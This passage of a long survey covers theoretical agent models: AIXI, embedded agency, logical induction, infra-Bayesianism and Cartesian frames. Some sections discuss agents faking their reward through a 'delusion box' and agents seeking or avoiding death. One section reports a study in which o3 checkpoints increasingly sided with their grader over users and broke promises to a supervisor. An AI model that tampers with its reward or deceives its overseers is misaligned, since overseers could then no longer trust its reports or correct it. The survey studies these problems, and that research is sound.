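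They also proved that learning can come close to the best program in a simple case, where a machine runs decision rules in sequence, as in the example with the deadline. If each rule it has learned is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and its estimate of each rule's quality is within δ, the resulting program is at most ε + 2δ worse than the best one. But the proof assumes that the tasks are separate episodes and that the machine finds out after each one how well it did.

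A person who tidies a workbench may not benefit until much later. Harutyunyan and colleagues, who use Kirsh's examples to argue for a principle besides reward, point out that this delay makes such habits hard to learn from reward. If the learner's state leaves out how the bench is arranged, the eventual benefit looks like noise. The learner might still acquire the habit through lucky exploration and a lot of averaging. The answer to the regress therefore leaves a hard learning problem, similar to the one that the deictic learners at MIT failed to solve.

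Kirsh noted that people discover some useful arrangements through practice and learn others from somebody else. An apprentice who copies a tidy workbench benefits from other people's trial and error, but a model that includes only the apprentice's own rewards would not explain where the arrangement came from.

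## AIXI and the agent outside its world, from 2000

A designer looking for a bounded-optimal program has to specify a machine and a set of environments. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter dropped both requirements when he introduced the agent AIXI in *Towards a universal theory of artificial intelligence based on algorithmic probability* (2000). AIXI has unlimited computing power and considers every environment that a computer program could produce. It combines decision theory, which needs the probabilities of outcomes, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which supplies them.

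Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculation. But it takes the reward-maximisation model to its limit, so its failures cannot be due to limited computing power or too few states.

### Every program at once

At each step k, AIXI chooses an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. It plans up to a final step m. *Intuitive Explanation of AIXI* gives the formula for its choice, which looks like this if the brackets after each operator show what it ranges over:

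aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(oₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be the environment. The last sum includes only programs that, given the actions from a₁ to aₘ, output exactly the observations and rewards in question. A program ℓ(q) bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler environments count for more. The square brackets contain the total reward from now on. Each Σ further left sums over what the environment might do at one step, and each "max" picks AIXI's best action at that step. The argmax returns the action to take now.

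For example, suppose a robot has two sockets to choose from and receives a reward of 1 whenever it plugs into a live one. It has two steps left and considers only three programs, with invented lengths:

| Program | Length | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left socket is always live | 2 bits | 1/4 | 4/7 |
| The right socket is always live | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2/7 |
| Left is live on odd steps, right on even steps | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/7 |

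If the robot tries the left socket at step 1, it has a 5/7 chance of a reward. If the socket is live, the robot should stay there, which will give another reward if the shortest program is true. If it is dead, the right socket must always be live, so the robot should switch. The second step adds an expected reward of 4/7 + 2/7, for a total of 11/7, or about 1.57. Starting with the right socket gives an expected total of only 8/7. So the robot goes left, and if the socket is live, the probability that it will always be live rises to 0.8.

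AIXI does the same with infinitely many programs. It uses its whole history, so it doesn't need a list of states, and nobody has to choose a small world for it. Some of Savage's difficulty remains, though, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language that swapped the lengths of the two shorter programs, the robot would start with the right socket.

AIXI also has weaker guarantees than its definition might suggest. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), it learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't. It may therefore never discover that a socket it has stopped trying would have been better. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a proof that this problem affects every agent that never randomises. If values run from 0 to 1, for any margin below a quarter there is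 an environment in which such an agent keeps falling short of the best possible value by more than that margin.

### The assumption in the formula

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist. It treats its policy as fixed, and nothing in the environment can overwrite that policy. They compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, as Demski and Garrabrant did with their example of Alexei. Such an agent is separate from its environment, affecting it only through actions and learning about it only through observations and rewards.

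Each "max" in the AIXI formula assumes that AIXI will still be there to choose the best action, whatever happens between now and step m.

In the usual illustration, AIXI runs on a computer inside a robot and might drop an anvil on the computer to see what would happen. The essay *The Problem with AIXI* argues that AIXI has no hypothesis in which its future behaviour depends on a physical object that can change. AIXI could learn to predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its own memory chips without considering that damage to the chips would change what it remembers.

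AIXI can still foresee something like death, as Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist who has studied such agents, explained in an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013). If the robot's sensors and motors are part of the environment, AIXI can predict that the anvil will destroy them and that it will then receive no more information or reward. Orseau thought the decoupled model was fairly safe to use as long as we can treat the skull as unbreakable and the brain as unaffected by age, drugs or heat.

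Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analysed how AIXI would treat death, which they defined as the end of its observations and rewards. AIXI's mathematics already allows for death, because the probabilities of everything it might observe next can add up to less than 1. They interpreted the shortfall as the probability of dying and proved that, for an agent that maximises reward, death is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever.

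Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent should do, but here it can, because death is still worth 0. The kitchen robot that wiped at every step earned 0.8 each time, for a total value of 8, so it was better off alive. If we subtract 1 from each reward, it earns −0.2 each time, for a total of −2, and death becomes the better option. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment will try to avoid death if rewards run from 0 to 1 and will seek it if they run from −1 to 0.

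They also proved that AIXI becomes more confident of surviving the longer it survives, whatever the true risk. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to a safe world and to one that has a 10% chance of killing it at each step. After 50 steps, it will be 99.5% sure that it is in the safe world. Only about one agent in 200 would last that long in the dangerous world, but any that did would be badly mistaken. AIXI may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as dropping the anvil, would kill it.

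The claim that AIXI cannot represent its own destruction is too strong if destruction means the end of its observations, but correct if it means damage to the process that makes its choices. AIXI cannot consider that a smaller anvil might leave it running but make it choose badly.

Hutter suggested that a person could watch AIXI and reduce its rewards as it starts to lift the anvil. *The Problem with AIXI* objects that this would not correct AIXI's beliefs, so its trainers would also have to discourage it from approaching a volcano. AIXI might generalise from a few such lessons, since a fairly short program can express the rule that dangerous-looking things lower the reward. An AIXI specialist quoted in the essay replied that humans understand death no more deeply than AIXI does and also drop anvils. That is a fair point about behaviour, but people who have been drunk or concussed can learn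 that their judgement depends on their brains, and AIXI has no hypothesis that would let it learn this.

### An agent too large for its own hypotheses

AIXI considers only environments that a program can produce, but AIXI itself is uncomputable. A world that contained AIXI would therefore not be among its hypotheses, which violates realizability, the assumption that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. AIXI would be wrong about a room that contained it, and about another AIXI it played a game against. Researchers have since developed versions of AIXI that predict their own actions, and some of these versions avoid the problem.

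AIXI's thinking also takes no time. The environment does not change while AIXI finishes an infinite calculation, whereas the machine in Russell and Subramanian's example had to decide before a deadline. Hutter proposed a computable version, AIXItl, which does at least as well as any other agent limited to time t and program length l. Its computation takes time of order t × 2^l (Hutter, 2007, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*), which multiplies t by about 10³⁰ for programs of only 100 bits. The designer also sets t and l, so nothing in the environment can slow AIXItl down or take away its memory.

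### The delusion box

AIXI receives its reward as part of its input, so it may be able to interfere with the reward before it arrives. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this by imagining a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the environment. At every step, the agent can program the box to replace its next observation with anything it likes. They asked which of four agents would use the box, assuming that each had explored enough to suspect it existed.

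An agent like AIXI, which maximises reward, would set the box to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. If P is the probability that the box exists and r is the average reward without it, using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, since the agent might do perfectly well in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

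P > 1/(2 − r)

For an agent that earns an average of 0.5 honestly, this happens when P reaches two-thirds.

An agent that tries to reach a goal as soon as possible would use the box too, because the test for reaching the goal also depends on observations. In Ring and Orseau's version, each step of delay halves the value of the goal. If the agent would need ten steps to reach the goal honestly and one to fake it, a probability of 1/512 that the box exists is enough to justify trying the box. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would have the box produce observations that are easy to predict.

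Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, because it tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and a signal it wrote itself rules out none. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the early version of this agent worked only in worlds without chance and might stare at a detuned television forever, because it would mistake noise for information. He was then finishing a paper on a version without this defect.

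Of the other agents, the reward maximiser can fake its reward and leave the rest of its observations alone, while the goal seeker and the predictor have to fake their observations and so lose sight of the world. This difference matters once the environment can also rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case that Ring and Orseau considered, the environment may replace the reward maximiser with a "simpleton" that sets the box to show a reward of 0. The agent then receives 1 at every step if and only if its program stays intact, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

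Ring and Orseau called most of these results "statements" with "arguments" because they did not have full proofs. The basic argument is still convincing, and it does not require an embedded agent, since the box is part of the environment. The agent that uses the box succeeds by its own formula, and the fault lies with the designer, who specified a signal when they wanted a clean kitchen.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, argued that a designer could avoid this by defining the agent's utility in terms of its model of the world instead of its inputs. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this a model-based utility function. A robot with such a function would gain nothing by covering its camera with a picture of a clean kitchen, because its model would still contain the dirt. The proposal depends on an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility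 Functions* concedes this but answers that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, like someone who tries to dry their hair with a pistol. A designer would also have to identify which part of the robot's learned model represents the kitchen.

### An agent made of bits

Orseau and Ring next removed the separation between agent and environment in stages. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), they showed that if the environment can change the agent's memory, the best policy sometimes needs randomness. The best policy for the robot in the corridor also needed randomness when the robot could not count its moves.

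If the environment can read the agent's program, no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that recognises its program and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), the environment also runs the program. The agent starts as a pattern of bits, π₁, somewhere in the world's memory. What happens to those bits afterwards depends on the laws of that world. The best agent is the starting pattern, at most l bits long, with the highest value of V, where

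V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum covers every pattern πₜ that might come next, and ρ gives each one's probability given what came before. The utility u scores how things have gone so far, from 0 to 1, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The equation has no actions or observations. AIXI's formula has a "max" at every step, but this one maximises only over the starting pattern. Orseau and Ring concluded that only whatever writes the initial program, such as a team of programmers, makes a genuine choice. Their equation also needs no time limit for the agent's thinking, because a slow pattern gets less done.

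One example uses a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and the utility is 1 for every step that the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy it. The best starting square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. The agent might build a wall or learn to dodge, and over time it might drift away from its original cells or become hard to tell apart from its surroundings.

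This definition covers everything that AIXI leaves out. The anvil is just another glider, thinking takes up time and space, and the agent can be damaged without being destroyed. But Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau had already answered the objection that removing inputs and outputs made the framework too general. He pointed out that a framework with inputs and outputs is general enough to describe a stone, as something that ignores its inputs and always gives the same output. And if a program can copy itself and spread across many machines, it is hard to say what counts as a single agent with its own inputs. If the resulting framework was difficult to work with, he said, the real world was to blame.

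Orseau and Ring showed that one can define the best embedded agent by maximising expected utility, so embeddedness does not rule out optimisation altogether. But their equation gives almost no information about what that agent would be like, and they admitted that they lacked insight into ρ, their symbol for the universe we live in. In their definition, a designer does the maximising instead of the agent, and would need to know the physics of the whole environment.

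### Whether training on reward produces a reward seeker

AIXI uses the delusion box because its formula ranks actions by future reward. A system trained with rewards need not contain anything like that formula. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward shapes a learner without having to become its goal. During training, a reward strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action, which could be a tendency to wipe dirty counters, with no representation of the reward. A robot trained this way might not seek out a delusion box even if it learned that one existed. A Q-learner that stumbled on the box would soon rate it highly, but AIXI would seek it out before ever trying it.

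Agents sometimes learn something other than what their rewards were for. In one experiment, an agent that received rewards for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. Turner's argument shows that training on reward does not have to produce a reward seeker, though it still could. The two outcomes are hard to tell apart, because a system whose goal is to help behaves the same as one whose goal is a high score whenever helping earns the high score.

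In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them in language models. They changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, and observed whether its behaviour changed to match.

They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of computer code and that users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy writes in the style it learned the grader prefers, both are putting the grader's preference above the users'. The documents had to give the grader and users opposing preferences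 because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

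They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not complete its task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. These are the rates at which they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
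|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It stopped lying when it came to believe that honesty would score well.

Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests gave similar results. One shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. Another shifted by 15 points, compared with 2.

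This is good evidence that training on reward can make a model care more about what its grader wants, although the trend over time comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not check. A model that sides with its grader is still very different from AIXI. It may want approval for its own sake, or only to stop its developers from modifying it, and the test cannot distinguish these motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that training could produce several other motives close to reward-seeking, with different risks. Even the classic reward seeker in that essay wants a high reward only in the current episode, while AIXI adds up rewards as far ahead as it can plan.

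Reward-seeking in trained models is therefore a matter of degree and can differ between kinds of task. Describing o3 as a reward maximiser would have helped little in predicting whether the early version kept its promise, but a great deal in predicting whether the late version did.

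## The embedded-agency problems, 2013 to 2021

Orseau and Ring define the best embedded agent as the one an outside designer would pick. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, instead asked how an agent inside the world could make good choices for itself. They published technical notes on this question from 2013, and Demski and Garrabrant later gathered the open questions into the survey that introduced Alexei and Emmy.

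The survey sorts these questions into four groups. Decision theory concerns how Emmy can choose an action when her choice is just another fact about her world. Embedded world-models are about how she can represent a world bigger than she is. Robust delegation is about trusting a successor, whether a machine she builds or her future self. Subsystem alignment is about keeping her parts from working against each other. Demski and Garrabrant saw all four as aspects of one puzzle and had no complete solution to any of them.

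### A choice with nothing to maximise

Alexei's video game is a function that turns button presses into pictures and a score. In principle, he can find the best move by comparing the scores that different buttons would produce, which is what "argmax" does in AIXI's formula. Emmy has no such function. She will take only one action, so to compare her options she needs counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if she did something that she will not do.

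Emmy might try to get these from probability theory. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of the action. But if she knows herself well enough to be certain that she won't take the action, both numbers are zero, and 0/0 is undefined.

The five-and-ten problem shows that an agent that relies on logical proofs can do something stranger. A program A must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its world U pays it the value of whichever bill it takes. A has the source code of both programs and spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "If A takes the five, U pays x, and if A takes the ten, U pays y." If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten.

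If A searches for long enough, it will take the five, even though one would expect it to take the ten. To see why, let P be the sentence "If A takes the five, U gives 5, and if A takes the ten, U gives 0."

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. A finds the proof and takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
3. U then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A does not take the ten. In logic, an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
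5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. A's proof system can carry out this reasoning and prove that conclusion.
6. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, any such system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P.
7. So P is provable, and A finds the proof and takes the five.

Step 6 is justified by Löb's argument, which uses a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to "If L is provable, then P." Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. By step 5, P is then true. So the system has proved that if L is provable, then P. This is equivalent to L, so the system has also proved L, and P follows.

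Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The statement A has proved is true, but only because A never takes the ten. For the same reason, it does not conflict with another statement A can prove, that U pays 10 if A takes the ten. The mistake is to treat the first statement as a guide to what taking the ten would achieve.

Löb's theorem can also be useful. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes two programs that can read each other's code, each of which cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem implies that they both cooperate. If the programs can search only for proofs up to a certain length, they still cooperate when the limit is high enough. Levine lists finding an explicit figure for that limit as an open problem.

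### Repairs and their costs

One possible fix is to have A search for short proofs first and act on the first comparison it finds. In this simple world, A would take the ten. But if the payoffs are harder to work out, the spurious proof can be the shorter one. Making A slightly unsure of its situation doesn't reliably help either. If A is 95% confident that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the same reasoning can still apply within that 95%.

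Vladimir Nesov proposed what is now known as the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that action. Doing so would make the proved statement false, so a sound proof system contains no such proof. The agent therefore can't conclude that the ten is worthless by first proving that it won't take the ten.

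This does not exclude every misleading proof. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that chooses between two actions. Action 1 yields 10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they are not, while action 2 yields 5. Since mathematicians are confident that the axioms are consistent, action 1 should yield 10. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove from those axioms that action 1 yields 10.

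Suppose the agent takes action 1. It must then have found the proof. The axioms also prove that it takes action 1, so they prove that it receives 10, and hence that they are consistent. But Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency, so these axioms must be inconsistent, and action 1 yields 0. The agent can therefore prove that action 1 yields 0, even though it can't prove that it won't take action 1, so it settles for 5.

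Causal decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein describe as the academic standard, instead represents the world as a graph of causes and effects in which one node stands for the agent's action. To evaluate an action, we set that node to the action, ignore whatever would normally determine it, and work out the effects. This gives the right answer to the five-and-ten problem, but somebody first has to draw the graph and decide which node is the agent's action. If a copy of the agent's program is running elsewhere, setting that node doesn't change the copy's action, even though identical programs with identical inputs would act alike.

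One could also change the logic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when applied to agents that reason about their own reasoning. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency. But Löb's theorem follows from a few plausible rules about provability, so a logic that still allows self-reference can avoid the theorem only by weakening at least one of those rules.

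A learning agent can use epsilon-exploration, which means occasionally trying each action at random. If A sometimes takes the ten, it will learn that the ten is worth 10. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore, or it may treat exploration as a special case that is irrelevant to its normal choices.

Even then, exploration can give the wrong answer. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, you are applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If you stole once, at random, you might go unpunished because the interviewer could not have foreseen it. But if you concluded that stealing pays and made it your policy, the interviewer would recognise this and not hire you.

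*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) builds testing into the definition of a rational agent. The agent faces repeated decisions and considers hypotheses that recommend actions and predict rewards. It must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that correctly predict high rewards. In the five-and-ten problem, a hypothesis that correctly predicts 10 for taking the ten would beat one that predicts 5 for taking the five. The agent still pursues reward, but it doesn't need to know in advance what every action would lead to. The theory is less useful for one-off choices because it relies on repeated decisions.

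Some problems depend on how the agent would have acted in other circumstances. Suppose Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she would like to show it, because Bob would then say 0. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever her card is high, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 every time and she loses 25 cents.

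Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, Alice does whatever she would have committed to before seeing her card. She therefore chooses a whole policy, as in solving an MDP, but here the payoff depends on the policy as well as on the action she takes. She can do this for two cards, but in real life her earlier self would have had to foresee every situation she might face.

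### A world that does not fit

Bayesian updating keeps one useful guarantee even without realizability, when the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses. If the agent gives a hypothesis an initial weight of w, the total logarithmic loss of the agent's predictions never exceeds that of the hypothesis's predictions by more than log₂(1/w) bits. For a weight of 1/8, the difference is at most three bits, however many predictions the agent makes.

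This helps only if at least one of the experts is good. Suppose a robot is estimating how often a clean kitchen gets dirty when left alone, and it considers only two answers, 20% and 80%. The true figure is 50%. The odds in favour of 80% quadruple each time the kitchen gets dirty and fall by the same factor each time it stays clean. After 100 observations, one outcome could easily have occurred ten more times than the other, and the robot would then favour one wrong answer by about a million to one. Given enough time, it would favour the other wrong answer just as strongly, and it would keep switching between them.

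A designer could fix this robot by adding 50% to its list, but an embedded agent has a harder problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a fully detailed model of its world would include a model of the agent itself, which would have to be as big as the whole agent. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) add that an exact Markov description of the physical world would need astronomically many states.

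The agent's model can also change the thing it models. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and have decided to build a different route from the one it shows, so no definite map can be right. Reflective oracles, a mathematical device from 2015, avoid such contradictions by giving random answers, but the agents that use them still need unlimited computing power.

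Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge a gap in the argument about size. A short description can generate an enormous world, so Emmy might know the exact laws of physics and how the universe began. She would have the right hypothesis but be unable to work out most of what follows from it. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this logical uncertainty, because it gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what the agent knows.

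### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine how far one can go in assigning probabilities to statements of arithmetic. In a framework from 1982, every true statement of arithmetic gets probability 1. A formula that defined these probabilities would therefore define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that. Mercier and colleagues then try a weaker version based on provability instead of truth. A formula can define some of these probabilities, but no program can compute them.

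So an agent that a computer can run has to hold probabilities that are not fully consistent, and it needs some other standard for them. Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed one in 2016, called logical induction. It treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The agent's probabilities are the share prices, which change from day to day as a slow process proves more theorems. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader who calculates reasonably fast and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices.

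*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) uses the example of whether the trillionth digit of π is 7. Suppose the agent keeps offering 20 cents for shares that pay $1 if a given digit is 7, for digits nobody has yet had time to compute. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sold these shares would pay out about 10 cents on average and make 10 cents on each. To stop losing money, the agent has to lower its price towards 10 cents, which gives it a sensible probability without knowing the digit.

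Logical inductors can also form beliefs about their own future prices. But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which presents the theory to philosophers, lists serious drawbacks. The algorithm wastes computing power, does not decide what to think about, and may take an extremely long time to reach good beliefs. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

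The five-and-ten problem also comes back. Suppose the agent chooses by looking at the prices of bets on what it would receive if it took the ten. If these prices are low, it takes the five and the bets are cancelled. A trader who pushed the prices down therefore loses nothing and can do it again the next day, as Garrabrant explained in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. Random exploration would make the trader lose money, but it brings back the difficulty with the security guard.

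### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, relaxes realizability by letting each hypothesis describe only part of the world. For example, a kitchen robot might assume that wiping leaves the counter clean at least 90% of the time and make no assumption about what people will do. Formally, such a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for each action. Any distribution in the set may apply, and a different one may apply each time. The agent chooses the action whose worst expected result is best.

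A householder who had never thought of the dog could not give it a probability, but the robot doesn't need to think of the dog as long as wiping still works 90% of the time when the dog has been in. But the robot may be too cautious. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 if the counter is clean at the next step, and wiping reduces the reward by 0.2. Wiping then guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7. Leaving the counter alone guarantees 0 if people might do anything, so the robot always wipes, even in a house where hardly anybody makes a mess.

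Appel and Kosoy proved in 2025 that an agent can learn to do about as well as the best guarantee available under any correct hypothesis on its list. In one standard setting, the shortfall per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of episodes, compared with 1/∛T under the previous best result. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth would therefore take about 100 times as many episodes instead of 1,000 times. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

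Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. In one experiment, it repeatedly chose between two levers. One paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also carried a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to being in a risky world, while ordinary Bayesian agents started with one. Regret here is the expected reward lost compared with the best possible policy:

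| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution prevented most of the catastrophes that the misinformed Bayesian agent suffered, but it gave up a lot of reward in safe worlds. The experiment is also a weak test of realizability, because even the misinformed agent gave risky worlds a probability of 1%. Its hypotheses included the truth, and only its initial estimate was bad. A better test would include a danger that the designers had left out of both agents' hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues' agent also chose well when its payoff depended on a prediction of its policy, but it already knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.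 So far, it handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change.

### Successors and parts

Because Emmy is part of the world, she can improve herself or build something cleverer than she is. She then has to trust decisions she can't predict in detail. If she trusts her future self because she trusts anything her own proof system proves, then by Löb's theorem that system is inconsistent. If she trusts her future self without a reason, she may put off a task forever, always expecting to do it later.

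Emmy also has to give her successor a goal, and any measurable goal may stop matching what she wants when something pursues it hard enough. One remedy is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few options instead of always taking the best one. Suppose the measure overstates the value of ordinary options by at most 0.02 on average. If Emmy picks at random from the top tenth of them, the average overstatement is at most 0.02/0.1, or 0.2. Picking from only the top hundredth raises this limit to 2. Quantilizing therefore gives up some performance for safety, and someone has to supply the list of ordinary options and estimate how much the measure overstates their value.

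Subsystem alignment covers similar conflicts inside a single agent. A search for a good program may turn up one that pursues a goal of its own, and this goal only has to match the searcher's in the cases the searcher checks. Demski and Garrabrant's example is evolution, which selected people for how well they reproduced. People ended up wanting many other things, and some now understand evolution well enough to work around it. Reward-maximisation models usually give the agent one objective, so they leave out these conflicts unless the modeller represents the parts as separate agents.

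### A policy that never changes

Alex Flint, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that people rely too heavily on the agent model. The model leaves out how the sensors and motors work and what hardware the agent runs on, and it usually treats the policy as fixed. Flint thought the model was fine for a program that plays Atari games and good enough for designing a robot vacuum cleaner, but he listed twelve ways it could mislead people or machines.

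One example is a person who puts off filing their taxes. They assume that next week they will be the same decision-maker and find the task just as worthwhile. But they may forget, and each delay strengthens the habit of delaying. Another example is a machine that tries to infer people's values from their behaviour. If it assumes that those values are fixed, it will misunderstand children, whose values change as they grow up.

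A defender could answer the first example by adding the strength of the habit to the state. A fixed policy can also produce changing behaviour if it depends on the agent's history. For instance, a Q-learner changes its table after every reward, but its update rule stays the same. This does not cover a change to the rule itself, such as a fault in the chip that stores it. Flint considered letting actions and observations modify the policy, but said that if every part of it can change, the basic theorems of reinforcement learning no longer apply.

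### Choosing where the agent ends

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) kept the boundary between agent and world but treated it as one of many possible ways to describe a situation. A Cartesian frame has a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environment states, and a rule that gives the resulting world for each pair. We can write it as a table with a row for each option, a column for each environment state, and the resulting world in each cell.

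Suppose the kitchen robot has a controller, which decides whether to wipe, and a power saver, which can block the motor. If we count only the controller as the agent, the frame looks like this:

| Controller | Power saver allows | Power saver blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe | Wiped | Not wiped |
| Leave alone | Not wiped | Not wiped |

This agent can prevent the counter from being wiped, but it can't ensure that the counter is wiped. If we count the whole robot as the agent, the power saver's decision becomes one of the agent's options, so the agent can ensure either result. We could also swap the rows and columns and treat the power saver as the agent. All three frames describe the same events, and the theory does not single out one of them as correct.

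Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, show how to move between more and less detailed descriptions of the world using a function that maps each detailed world to a simpler version. For example, the simpler version might distinguish whether Amy has a sandwich or spaghetti for lunch but ignore the colour of her socks. They hope this will help with Savage's question of whether the best act in a small world is still the best in a larger one. The function lets them state the question precisely, but they don't offer a test for when a small world is good enough.

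In this framework, an agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of choosing between them according to that fact. Someone who can see the weather, for example, can take an umbrella if and only if it is raining. So an agent can't observe a fact that it controls. To observe whether it was going to take the ten, A would need an option of taking the ten if and only if it did not take it.

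A Cartesian frame therefore rules out the kind of self-knowledge that caused trouble in the five-and-ten problem, but a real program that can read its own code might still work out what it will do. The frame also assumes that the agent can choose any row, and Emmy's difficulty was to explain what "can choose" means for an agent whose construction already determines its choice.

### Are these only problems for ideal agents?

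A practical engineer might reply that these problems concern imaginary agents that reason perfectly or search through endless proofs. The engineer would add that real systems use approximations and learn from experience, so a robot can be built to pick up a $10 bill without resolving the problems raised by Löb's theorem.

Demski and Garrabrant accept part of this. They do not predict that real machines will fail at the five-and-ten problem, and they do not object to theories that nobody could run. They also think AIXI can teach us something about real agents, to the extent that those agents do roughly Bayesian updating over roughly adequate hypotheses. But they argue that a version of AIXI that needed less computation would not be enough, because Emmy must also solve several problems of a different kind.

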